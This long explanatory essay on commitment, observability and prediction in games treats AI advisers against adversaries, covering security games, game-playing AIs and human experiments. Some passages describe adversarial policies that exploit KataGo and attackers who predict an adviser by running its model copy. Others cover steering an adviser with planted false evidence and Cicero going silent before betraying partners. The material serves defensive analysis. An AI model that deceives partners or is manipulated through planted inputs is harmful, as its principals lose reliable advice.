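In a negotiation, for example, the principal can hold firm (*a*) or concede a point (*b*), and the other side can dig in (*c*) or settle (*d*). The principal's payoff is exactly 1 higher from holding firm than from conceding, whatever the other side does, so an adviser that takes the other side's behavior as fixed will always recommend *a*. The other side's best response to *a* is to dig in, which gives the principal a payoff of 1. A reviewer who replayed the other side's recorded choices would find no fault with this advice, since *a* beats *b* against every one of them.

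The principal would gain 2 from getting the other side to settle, which is more than conceding costs. Suppose the adviser's known policy is to recommend *b* with probability *β*, and the principal follows it. Digging in then pays the other side 1 − *β* on average, and settling pays it *β*. It will settle if *β* is at least one half, and the principal will earn

3(1 − *β*) + 2*β* = 3 − *β*.

The principal earns the most, 2.5, when *β* = 1/2. The adversary is indifferent at that point, so a sensible adviser would recommend *b* slightly more often. At 51%, the principal earns 2.49.

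Such a policy needs a real commitment. Conitzer notes that if the principal only promised to play *b*, it would always have a reason to break the promise, and the other side would anticipate that and hold its position. von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a commitment that holds and that the adversary observes gives the principal at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium or *correlated equilibrium* of the game without commitment. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator gives each player a private recommendation that the player has reason to follow.

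Leaking the day's recommendation would still do harm here. The other side would settle when the recommendation was *b* and dig in when it was *a*, so the even mixture would earn only 1.5. Recommending *b* every day would earn 2, and it becomes the better policy once recommendations leak more than half the time.

### How likely does observation have to be?

The figure of 2.5 assumes that the other side sees the policy. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which it does so with some probability, written here as *π*, and otherwise has to choose without seeing it. Against an opponent who sees the policy, the even mixture earns 2.5 where constant *a* earns 1, a gain of 1.5. Against one who does not, the mixture has no influence and simply costs 0.5, because on half the days the principal plays the action worth 1 less. Commitment therefore pays if

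1.5*π* > 0.5(1 − *π*), which means *π* > 1/4.

This threshold does not depend on what an opponent who cannot see the policy believes, because *b* is worse than *a* by the same amount against *c* and *d*. (Such an opponent might still predict the policy, which would raise the principal's payoff further.)

An adviser can be right to recommend the mixture even when it is quite unsure whether anybody is watching. At even odds of being observed, the mixture yields 1.5 on average, even if an opponent who sees nothing always digs in. The threshold for *π* is specific to these payoffs. In general it equals the loss from an unobserved commitment divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from an observed one, so an adviser needs estimates of both to decide whether *π* is high enough.

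### When the principal overrides the adviser

The principal can ignore the adviser's recommendations, and in this game has a reason to ignore half of them. On any day when the advice is *b*, switching to *a* raises the principal's payoff by 1, as long as the other side does not change its behavior.

Suppose the principal replaces a fraction *r* of the *b* recommendations with *a*. The other side responds to what the principal actually does, so the quantity that has to reach one half is *β*(1 − *r*). The adviser must therefore recommend *b* with probability

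*β* = 1 / (2(1 − *r*)).

If the principal overrides one *b* recommendation in five, the adviser has to recommend *b* on 62.5% of days. If the principal overrides half of them, the adviser has to recommend *b* every day. If the principal overrides more than half, he chooses *b* less than half the time even when the adviser always recommends it, so the other side digs in and the adviser might as well go back to recommending *a*.

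An adviser that attempts the commitment but ignores overrides does worse than one that never attempts it. With *r* = 0.2 and *b* recommended half the time, the principal plays *b* on 40% of days, the other side digs in, and the principal earns 0.6 instead of 1. Overestimating *r* is much safer than underestimating it. An adviser that plans for 30% when the true rate is 20% still earns the principal 2.43, but one that plans for 20% when the true rate is 30% earns 0.56. Overrides are less dangerous in the two-gate game. If an officer cancels one side-gate posting in five, the guard is at the main gate 80% of the time, and the loss rises only from 0.75 to 0.8.

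*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some evidence on how military users treat AI advice. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. The rate of what the researchers call algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

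That last figure counts cases where the participant did not switch after correct advice, and it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to switch. Reading it as an override rate of about 0.44, just inside the limit of one half, would therefore be a mistake. The researchers describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as the design would produce without that limit (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of nine conditions).

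The rounds with wrong advice are more informative. In those rounds, the researchers' statistical model estimates an 8.3% chance of following the AI for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Recommendation *b* resembles wrong advice that the user can check, since *a* is plainly better on any single day. Officers who are good at catching an adviser's mistakes might override *b* far more than half the time, and the commitment would fail because of their competence. The comparison is loose, though, because participants had no reason to think that a wrong identification served a larger purpose. A principal who has agreed to the whole policy in advance and knows why it includes *b* may follow it more faithfully. Cadets did respond to what they were told about the source, and switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested.

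### Airport police and air marshals

Security agencies have used advisers of this kind for years. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, dates the first to 2007 and credits Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California. ARMOR, at Los Angeles International Airport, randomizes where police set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. IRIS assigns armed marshals to commercial flights for the US Federal Air Marshal Service. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, also lists the Coast Guard's port patrols and trials in airport passenger screening and wildlife protection.

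ARMOR and IRIS both compute a Stackelberg policy, which assumes that an attacker will study the patrols and then pick the best target. Korzhyk and colleagues cite some support for this assumption, including a terrorist manual which shows that attackers collect much of their information from public sources. But they also note that surveillance takes resources, undercover officers are hard to spot, and an attacker without an insider may not bother to watch. An agency that cannot tell whether anybody is watching has to choose between a Stackelberg policy and a Nash policy.

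Their main result is that in many security games every Stackelberg policy for the defender is also a Nash policy, so the agency does not have to choose between the two. In these games the defender spreads patrols over a set of targets and the attacker picks one. Guarding a target always makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but the two sides may value the targets differently, so the game need not be zero-sum. The result requires that a patrol able to cover some group of targets can also cover any part of that group.

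The proof starts from the fact that the defender's Nash policies are exactly those that make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Suppose a Stackelberg policy left the attacker a better option than a Nash policy does. The defender could then guard each of the attacker's favorite targets slightly more heavily while keeping them the favorites. The attacker would still choose one of them, and the defender would be better prepared, so the original policy cannot have been the best one to commit to. The proof needs the condition on patrols because the defender has to adjust the coverage of each target separately.

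Los Angeles airport meets the condition because each patrol there covers a single target. ARMOR can therefore recommend the same mixture whether or not an attacker is watching. In the researchers' model, the policy remains an equilibrium for any value of *π*. This assumes that an attacker who cannot observe the patrols plays an equilibrium strategy.

Air marshals don't meet this condition. A marshal who flies out has to fly back and would respond to a hijacking on either flight, so cannot protect only one of them. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker has no interest in 3 or 4. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the patrol is there and 9 if it isn't, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 or −3. An adviser that takes the attacks as given keeps the patrol at targets 1 and 2, because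 no attacks occur at 3 or 4. But under constant guard, target 2 is the attacker's better option, and the defender gets −2. If the patrol visibly spends half its time at targets 3 and 4, target 1 becomes just attractive enough to draw the attack, and the defender gets 9.5 on average.

The equivalence can also fail when the attacker can strike several targets at once, even if every patrol covers only one. In another of their examples, the defender has one guard and the attacker can strike two of three targets. If target 1 is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For targets 2 and 3, the loss is 3 each if unguarded and nothing if guarded. If the attacker isn't watching, target 1 will be hit anyway and a guard there saves only 1, so the Nash policy divides the guard's time between the other two, and the average loss is 12.5. If the attacker is watching, guarding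 target 1 two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time is just enough to shift both attacks to targets 2 and 3, which reduces the average loss to 5. If the defender uses this deterrent policy and the attacker isn't watching, target 1 is still hit, but the average loss is only 0.33 higher than under the Nash policy. With these numbers, deterrence is worth attempting if the chance that the attacker is watching is above about 4%.

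To see how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the attacker could strike only one target, the Stackelberg policy was not a Nash policy in fewer than 6% of games, even where the condition on patrols did not hold, and this share fell to zero as the number of possible patrols grew. That is encouraging for air marshals, who have many possible tours, most covering two flights. Mismatches were much more common with two or three simultaneous attacks, across a wide range of settings. Real payoffs are not random, so these percentages do not carry over to actual airports, but they suggest that an adviser should ask early on whether the adversary can act in several places at once.

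### Observation through noise

An adversary who watches a policy will sometimes misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. In the negotiation game, suppose the principal commits to a single action and the other side misreads it 1% of the time. If the other side is certain that the principal has chosen *b*, it will dismiss any sign of *a* as a misreading and settle anyway. The principal can then switch to *a* and get 3. Because the principal has this incentive to switch, the other side can't be certain of *b*, and the only predictable outcome left is *a* against *c*, with a payoff of 1.

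*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* showed that this argument depends on ruling out mixed strategies. In the negotiation game, the principal could play *a* on 1% of days, exactly as often as the other side misreads. A sign of *a* is then equally likely to be real or mistaken, and the other side can respond to it by digging in about half the time. This penalizes *a* enough to make the principal indifferent between the two actions. The average payoff is about 1.99, compared with 2 for a commitment to *b* that the other side observes perfectly. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended this defense to games with more players. For nearly all payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise survives when the noise is small.

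In a laboratory experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, the behavior of experienced players also did not support Bagwell's prediction. The experiment used four versions of a game close to Bagwell's own example, each with a different signal quality.

The dispute has since moved from noisy observation to costly observation. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the leader were invisible. The logic resembles Bagwell's, since a follower who is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, replied that when the follower can choose how much to spend on a sharper signal, there is a mixed equilibrium that fully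 preserves the value of commitment.

Much of this disagreement is about which of several equilibria to expect, and theory alone is unlikely to settle it. The fairly modest practical lesson for an adviser is that a principal who benefits from being watched should make watching easy, for instance by publishing the policy and a record of actions taken under it.

### Learning the policy from a few observations

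More often the adversary has to infer the odds from a limited number of days. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied a follower who counts how often the leader has taken each action and best-responds to those frequencies. They found that the exact Stackelberg mixture is usually a poor choice outside zero-sum games, because it leaves the follower indifferent between responses. In one of their examples, the leader's payoff drops from 1/2 to 0.

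The same thing happens in the negotiation game. If the principal plays *b* exactly half the time and the other side watches for 25 days, it will see more *a* than *b* with probability one half. It then refuses to concede, and the principal's average payoff is 1.5 rather than 2.5. Watching for longer barely helps, because the other side is still about as likely to see more *a* as more *b*.

The remedy is to move the mixture away from the boundary. If the principal plays *b* 70% of the time, the other side has a 98% chance of reaching the right conclusion after 25 days, and the principal earns about 2.27. With 101 days of observation, a smaller margin is enough, and playing *b* 60% of the time earns about 2.36. Muthukumar and Sahai proved that commitments with a suitable margin approach the full Stackelberg payoff as observations accumulate, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*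 after *N* observations. In their simulations of random security games with five targets, such policies did much better on average than the exact Stackelberg mixture. So even when the same equilibrium policy is right for the defender with or without observation, it may need a small adjustment, because the defender cares which of several equally attractive targets the attacker picks.

They also asked whether a leader could gain by keeping the follower confused. The possible gain shrinks at about the same rate, so an adviser whose conduct is visible for a long time gains little by obscuring its policy. None of these precautions is necessary in zero-sum games, because the equilibrium policy is already chosen for the most damaging response, and an adversary who misjudges the odds can only help the principal.

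### When the adversary sees only part of the policy

An attacker can observe some measures but not others. For example, it can count the uniformed guards at a door but not the plainclothes officers behind it. Conitzer models this by sorting the leader's actions into groups. The follower can learn how often the leader uses each group, but not which actions it chooses within a group. The leader can therefore build a reputation for how often it uses each group. Within a group, it has to play whatever is best at the time, because the follower would not notice a deviation or believe a promise.

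In Conitzer's example, the leader has four actions and earns 2 if the follower can distinguish none of them, 3.5 if the follower can only tell the first two from the last two, and 6.5 if the follower can distinguish them all. Making more actions distinguishable never lowers the best payoff the leader can reach, though that payoff can jump at any stage. In randomly generated games, most of the benefit came from the first division into two groups. A principal who can publish only a rough outline of a policy, such as how many nights a week the compound has a visible guard, may therefore still get most of the benefit.

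*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) is less reassuring. It shows that a leader with partial commitment can end up worse off than with none. In its example, two identical firms choose how much to produce. The leader can first commit either to an output between 1/8 and 1/3 or to one outside that range. If it chooses the second option, the rival may expect an output of only 1/8 and produce heavily itself. The leader's best permitted output is then 1/8, so the rival's expectation is correct. To avoid this, the leader chooses the first option and produces 1/3, earning a profit of about 0.08. It would have earned 0.12 without any commitment and 0.40 with full commitment.

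The two papers do not conflict, because Conitzer assumes that the players reach the equilibrium that is best for the leader, while Bizzotto and colleagues also consider the others. In their duopoly example, another equilibrium gives the leader the full 0.12. They also prove that the leader cannot fall below its worst no-commitment payoff if the options divide its choices into unbroken ranges, such as "at most 100 units" and "more than 100 units". The same outcomes arise if the leader chooses freely and the rival learns only which category the choice falls into. An adversary who has part of an adviser's policy is in a position close to this rival's. A principal who can reveal only part of a policy would do well to reveal a simple limit and avoid categories that lump extreme actions together.

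### Conditions under which observation changes the advice

An adviser in a zero-sum game that recommends the equilibrium policy and keeps each day's recommendation secret can ignore the question of observation. So can one in a security game where patrols can cover targets singly and the attacker strikes only once, apart from a small margin against misreading. Observation should change the advice in these cases:

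- The adversary may see a recommendation before the principal acts on it. If this happens often enough, the adviser should randomize less or stop altogether.
- The adviser is exploiting a habit that the adversary would drop on learning the policy.
- A visible policy could draw the adversary toward a choice that suits the principal better. The chance of observation must be high enough to cover the cost of a commitment that nobody sees, and the principal must follow the unattractive recommendations often enough to make it real.
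- The adversary will see only a few days of conduct, or only broad categories of action, and the game is not zero-sum. The adviser should then leave a margin for misreading and choose carefully what to reveal.

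## What if the adversary can predict the advice without seeing it?

An attacker who has never seen a guard posting or watched the gates can still try to predict where the guard will be. Suppose the attacker knows that an AI advises the officer who posts the guard, and guesses that it will recommend protecting the main gate, which is more valuable. The side gate then looks like the better target. The officer expects this and sends the guard to the side gate instead. But if the attacker expects the officer to overrule the AI, the main gate looks like the better target again. Each further step of this reasoning can change one side's plan, and there is no obvious place to stop.

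### Stopping after a few steps

*Level-k* models assume that people take only a few of these steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent and might toss a coin. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

| Level | Guard chooses | Attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coin toss | coin toss |
| 1 | main gate | main gate |
| 2 | main gate | side gate |
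| 3 | side gate | side gate |
| 4 | side gate | main gate |
| 5 | main gate | main gate |

After level 4 the pattern repeats. If the attacker is at level 1 or above, an adviser that knows the level can stop every attack by reasoning exactly one step further, but a wrong guess can lead to a large loss. For example, an adviser that expects a level-2 attacker sends the guard to the side gate. A level-1 attacker then gets through the main gate, causing a loss of 3.

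*Cognitive hierarchy* models are more forgiving, because each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Suppose 30% of attackers are at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 30% at level 2. Then 55% of attacks come at the main gate. Guarding it every night loses 0.45 on average, while the equilibrium mixture loses 0.75.

People do seem to stop early. In the 11-20 game, devised by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. The natural starting point is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. About three quarters of the participants in the original experiment asked for 17, 18 or 19, which is one to three steps from 20, compared with 45% in equilibrium.

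Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, used this game to build a predictor of play in unfamiliar games. They instructed copies of the language model GPT-4o to reason at different depths, and picked the mixture of instructions that best matched the 11-20 data. They then drew 1,500 games at random from 883,320 new ones and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.38 times the probability that a Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times the probability that a standard cognitive hierarchy model did. The cognitive hierarchy model also assumes limited depth of reasoning, yet it seems to have done slightly worse than equilibrium, so limited depth alone can't explain the agents' success. Their success probably also depended on what GPT-4o had learned about people in training.

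These results come from people playing a new game for the first time, so they are a reasonable guide for an adviser whose principal faces an inexperienced opponent once. An enemy staff with weeks to plan may think further ahead, and could use a similar model to predict what the principal will do.

### A policy that survives prediction

An equilibrium policy ends the regress without any estimate of how deeply the attacker thinks. The attacker gains nothing by predicting the three-quarters mixture, so further rounds of mutual prediction make no difference. Such a policy is hard to find when a contest has far more than two options, but the best evidence that it can be done comes from game-playing AI.

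*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays the board wargame Stratego. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's identity is revealed only in battle. Ataraxos learned by *self-play*, which means it played against itself and shifted probability toward decisions that led to wins. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle through strategies, much as the guard and attacker do. The developers damped the cycles with a penalty that kept the policy random early in training and with smaller and smaller updates later. During a match, a separate *belief network* estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out candidate moves under many such estimates before it chooses one.

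The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match was a fair test of whether an opponent could beat its policy by learning to predict it, because the developers told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt, spread the 20 games over three weeks, and paid him extra for each win. He had every reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. An earlier program, DeepMind's DeepNash, won 42 of 50 counted games online in 2022 against people who did not know they were facing a machine with a fixed strategy. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

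Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026) presents Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. The paper shows two quite different positions linked by nine levels of "I think that you think". Obscuro cuts short this regress about what each side knows by dropping any position it has ruled out once it can tell that the opponent must be aware of this. To handle the regress about what each side will do, it computes an approximate Nash equilibrium for what remains, looks further ahead, and repeats until its time runs out.

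Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human, who had a night to study the first ten. It randomizes among at most three moves, and only when it estimates that doing so is safe. It scored 70% against a version that randomized more freely, probably because an approximate equilibrium sometimes assigns probability to bad moves.

A third system plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two armies expand across a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained it for seven days on four graphics processors by plain self-play, rewarding it only for winning. They then left one fixed version on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, even though the first of them had 256 games in which to find a flaw.

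None of these systems models the particular opponent across games.

| System | Method | What it represents about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | Self-play plus search | Hidden pieces, as if the opponent played like Ataraxos |
| Obscuro | Equilibrium search during the game | Possible positions, sampled without regard to the opponent's habits |
| Generals.io agent | Self-play, no search | Clues from the current game, such as where the enemy base probably is |

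An older result is a harder test of prediction. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat top professionals even though its team gave them a log each evening of every hand it had held that day. A poker player might normally see a third of an opponent's hands. Noam Brown, who developed Libratus, describes the match in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

### Superhuman but beatable

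An AI with a strong winning record can still have flaws that an adversary can exploit. Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, and the program KataGo plays it far better than people do. Researchers trained adversaries solely to beat KataGo. Their best-known attack tricks the program into letting the adversary capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. The adversaries lose even to amateurs, so they had learned a flaw in KataGo and very little about Go. The attack also works on several other strong programs, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research.

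Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. None of them withstood freshly trained adversaries.

- **Training on positions from known attacks.** KataGo's developers began adding these in December 2022. A year later, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a new attacker won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 27% at 65,536, which is far more search than it needs to beat people.
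- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** After nine rounds the defended program resisted every earlier attacker, but a new one won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.
- **A different type of neural network.** The original attack still worked.

No later work appears to have solved the problem. Ataraxos, Obscuro and the Generals.io agent played mostly against people, who may miss weaknesses that a program trained to look for them would find. Measuring exploitability directly would be more informative, but it is hard in games this large. An adversary with a copy of an adviser could train a program to find its weaknesses, and these would not be evident from the adviser's good record against ordinary opponents.

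### The price of exploiting a weak opponent

Equilibrium play is cautious, so against the attacker who tosses a coin, it loses 0.25 a night more than guarding the main gate would. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) measured what a program can gain by learning an opponent's habits instead. They used Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with only six cards, so a computer can find the equilibrium and the exact best response to any opponent.

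StratFormer tracks how often an opponent folds, calls and raises. The researchers first trained it to predict opponents while playing the equilibrium strategy, then to shift toward the best response, with larger shifts against weaker opponents. They tested it against twelve opponents with fixed habits and one that played the equilibrium. Amounts are in *big blinds* (a standard betting unit) per hand.

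| Opponent | Most that a perfect exploiter could win | StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | −0.050 |
| Calls somewhat too often | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Raises somewhat too often | 0.46 | +0.173 |
| Plays too many hands, very aggressively | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Raises far too often | 1.26 | +0.821 |

The average gain over the twelve opponents was 0.106, but about two thirds of the total came from the last one in the table. Without it, the average would be 0.04. The loss to the moderate over-caller is more worrying, because that opponent had a real weakness. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against an opponent who rarely folds, so a program can apparently identify a habit correctly and still respond to it badly.

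The loss of 0.050 to the equilibrium player also understates the risk, because an equilibrium player does not try to punish deviations. None of the opponents changed strategy, so the study did not measure how much an opponent could win by faking a habit and then dropping it.

A related problem arises in Ataraxos, whose search assumes that the opponent plays as Ataraxos does. Its developers keep the search's choice close to the trained policy. When they removed that constraint, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it achieves without search. The search had exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that other opponents did not share.

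Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a player can exploit an opponent safely, by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. In the two-gate game, both gates are worth 0.75 to the attacker against the three-quarters mixture, so neither choice is a mistake and any attempt at exploitation risks doing worse than equilibrium play. Suppose there is also a third gate, which the mixture leaves unguarded and where a successful attack causes a loss of only 0.5. An attacker who tries it gets 0.25 less than the other gates offer. The adviser can then guard the main gate with certainty for one night, which risks a loss of 1 instead of 0.75, and still do no worse overall than equilibrium play.

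### When several players negotiate

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who adopts it. Suppose two firms must agree on a technical standard. The firm whose standard wins earns 3, the other earns 1, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree. Agreeing on either standard is an equilibrium. If each firm's adviser recommends holding out for the firm's own standard, each recommendation is part of an equilibrium, but both firms earn nothing. With three or more players, two can also combine against a third.

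The board game Diplomacy has both problems. Seven players make and break alliances while competing for territory. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, which plays a version without talking, and Cicero, which negotiates in English. Dharna and colleagues note that both relied substantially on data about human play. Ataraxos could ignore how people usually play, but a Diplomacy program has to anticipate what people will take as friendly or hostile, because it needs their cooperation to win.

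That dependence makes a program's habits worth studying. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, explains that its messages had to match its plans. When Cicero was about to betray somebody, a filter rejected the honest messages as harmful to its position, so it sent nothing. A player who knew this could have treated silence as a warning.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that some of their opponents were machines. Cicero won 20. The players' accuracy at identifying Cicero rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also lied to Cicero in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other, calculated from the paper's counts. The paper reports these lies as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people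 sent, which makes the gap look larger because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other.

Cicero's suggestions changed a human player's plans 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from people. Players may have recognized that Cicero was a machine, or its messages may have been less persuasive. Cicero won mainly through tactics. When copies of it played each other, starting with the best country instead of a middling one helped 14 times as much as the most useful form of communication.

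### Language models have recognizable styles

A general-purpose language model does not compute an equilibrium unless somebody gives it the tools. It may instead have habits that an adversary could learn. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) analyzes nearly 32,000 decisions from seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for such habits. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

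The researchers recorded how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round and called the result a strategic fingerprint. The table shows part of it for a tournament in which three companies' models played each other. The last column shows what an opponent who always defects would earn per round in a long match, calculated from those fingerprints.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after both defected | Constant defector's average payoff |
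|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 39.7% | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 16.3% | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.1% | 1.57 |

An opponent who always cooperates would score a little under 3 against any of the models. Constant defection would score well below that against Gemini or GPT-4o mini, but slightly above it against Claude. An adversary who knew which model was advising the other side would therefore have some reason to adjust its behavior. The calculation assumes that the models react only to the previous round, although they saw up to 20 past moves and might have cooperated less over time with a constant defector.

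Gemini's style was less stable than GPT-4o mini's. Gemini cooperated 85.2% of the time when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, but only 2.2% of the time when that chance was 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time in the 75% condition. To predict Gemini, an adversary would need to know what it had been told about the situation as well as which model it was. The models also took their opponents into account. About three quarters of their written explanations mentioned the opponent's behavior or likely strategy, though other language models classified the explanations and disagreed about what counted.

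The percentages from the tournaments are a poor guide to current advisers, because the models were small and are now old, each condition ran only once, and a principal's own instructions could change a model's style. But the method would be easy to apply to current advisers, since anyone with access to a model can give it thousands of invented situations and tabulate the answers.

### What a copy of the model reveals

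Suppose the attacker at the two gates can run a copy of the adviser's model. If the guard follows the three-quarters mixture and uses a private source of random numbers to draw each night's posting, the attacker learns only the odds, which don't help him. If the model itself picks the gate, the copy may pick the same one. Let *c* be the chance that the copy correctly predicts tonight's posting, and assume this chance is the same for both gates. An attacker who goes to the gate the copy didn't pick succeeds with probability *c*. The average loss is therefore 1.5*c*, since the mixture loses 1.5 on average when every posting leaks.

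At *c* = 1/2, the copy predicts the advice no better than a coin flip, and the loss is the usual 0.75. At *c* = 0.7, the loss is 1.05, which is worse than guarding the main gate every night. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question and the attacker can reproduce its inputs, *c* is 1.

An adversary rarely has all the inputs, so running its own copy of the model would give it only a range of likely recommendations. The prisoner's dilemma tournaments don't show how well one copy of a current model predicts another's strategic advice when the two have different information, so that still has to be tested. Making the random draw outside the model is an easy precaution whatever the tests show.

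### Steering an adviser through its inputs

An adversary who can predict how an adviser responds to information may also be able to choose some of that information. The Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed a theory of this in the 1960s, called *reflexive control*. One side gives its opponent grounds for a decision, selected so that the opponent apparently chooses freely but makes the choice the first side wants. To do this, the first side must model how the opponent reasons, which is easy if the opponent is a predictable adviser.

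An adviser that best-responds to the last ten attacks recommends the main gate if at least three of them came there, and the side gate otherwise. An attacker who knows this rule can always predict where the guard will be, because the adviser's data are the attacker's own attacks. The attacker can repeat a cycle of eleven attacks. The first eight hit the side gate while the guard is at the main gate. Only two of the last ten attacks were then at the main gate, so the adviser moves the guard to the side gate. The next three attacks hit the main gate, which brings the guard back there. Every attack succeeds, and the average loss is 17/11, or about 1.55 a night, roughly twice the equilibrium loss.

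The equilibrium adviser ignores the log and can't be baited this way, but it still relies on an estimate of the loss from a break-in at each gate. Suppose the attacker plants a document suggesting that a break-in at the side gate would also cause a loss of 3. The adviser then splits the guard's time evenly, the attacker goes to the main gate, and the loss rises to 1.5. Equilibrium advice protects a principal whose policy the adversary can predict, but that protection can fail if the adviser relies on false information.

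Cases of people steering other people are well documented. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to suggest that the main landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and German divisions stayed there for weeks after the invasion began. In the documented attacks on KataGo, programs steered another program through their own moves, the only inputs they controlled.

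Diplodocus may have steered a human player in one game. Zijlstra recalls that it seized an Austrian home territory from him, then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units in ways that had no tactical use. He took this as an offer of alliance and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. This is one player's recollection of one game, and it doesn't show that Diplodocus represented his beliefs, because a program trained to win could have made the same moves without doing so.

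It is still conjecture that an enemy has steered a military advisory AI in the field by feeding it selected evidence. An enemy has the means to try, because it can fake some of the messages, images and posts that such systems read. Success would be hard to confirm even afterward, because an investigator would have to know what the AI would have recommended without the planted evidence.

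## How do people react when the other side has an AI adviser?

The attacker in the two-gate game always picks the gate that benefits it most. Real opponents may adapt more slowly, or may react to an AI in ways that gain them nothing. Experiments with people offer some evidence, but most of the researchers focused more on how people use an AI's help than on the person on the other side.

### A partner who lets ChatGPT decide

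The largest experiment concerns delegation, where the AI makes the decision itself, so it is only indirect evidence about advice. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five two-player games online. One player in each pair had ChatGPT's support. If ChatGPT took over that player's decision, the player still received the payoff, so the partner's choices always affected a real person.

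In the disclosed conditions, the player without AI support made two choices in each game, one for if the partner decided and one for if ChatGPT did. In the undisclosed conditions, that player made one choice without knowing who was deciding.

| Choice by the player without AI | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 73% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 49% |
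| Cooperates in the stag hunt, where cooperation pays best if both do it | 77% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular option when both gain by matching | 69% | 60% |

Average expected payoffs were 6% lower when players knew that they faced ChatGPT. When they did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they treated the partner much like a known human, although they expected other people to delegate. On a 0-to-1 index of cooperative behavior, they averaged 0.71, compared with 0.69 toward a known human and 0.65 toward a known AI. Players who could delegate secretly did so for 42% of their decisions. The version in *PNAS Nexus* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern.

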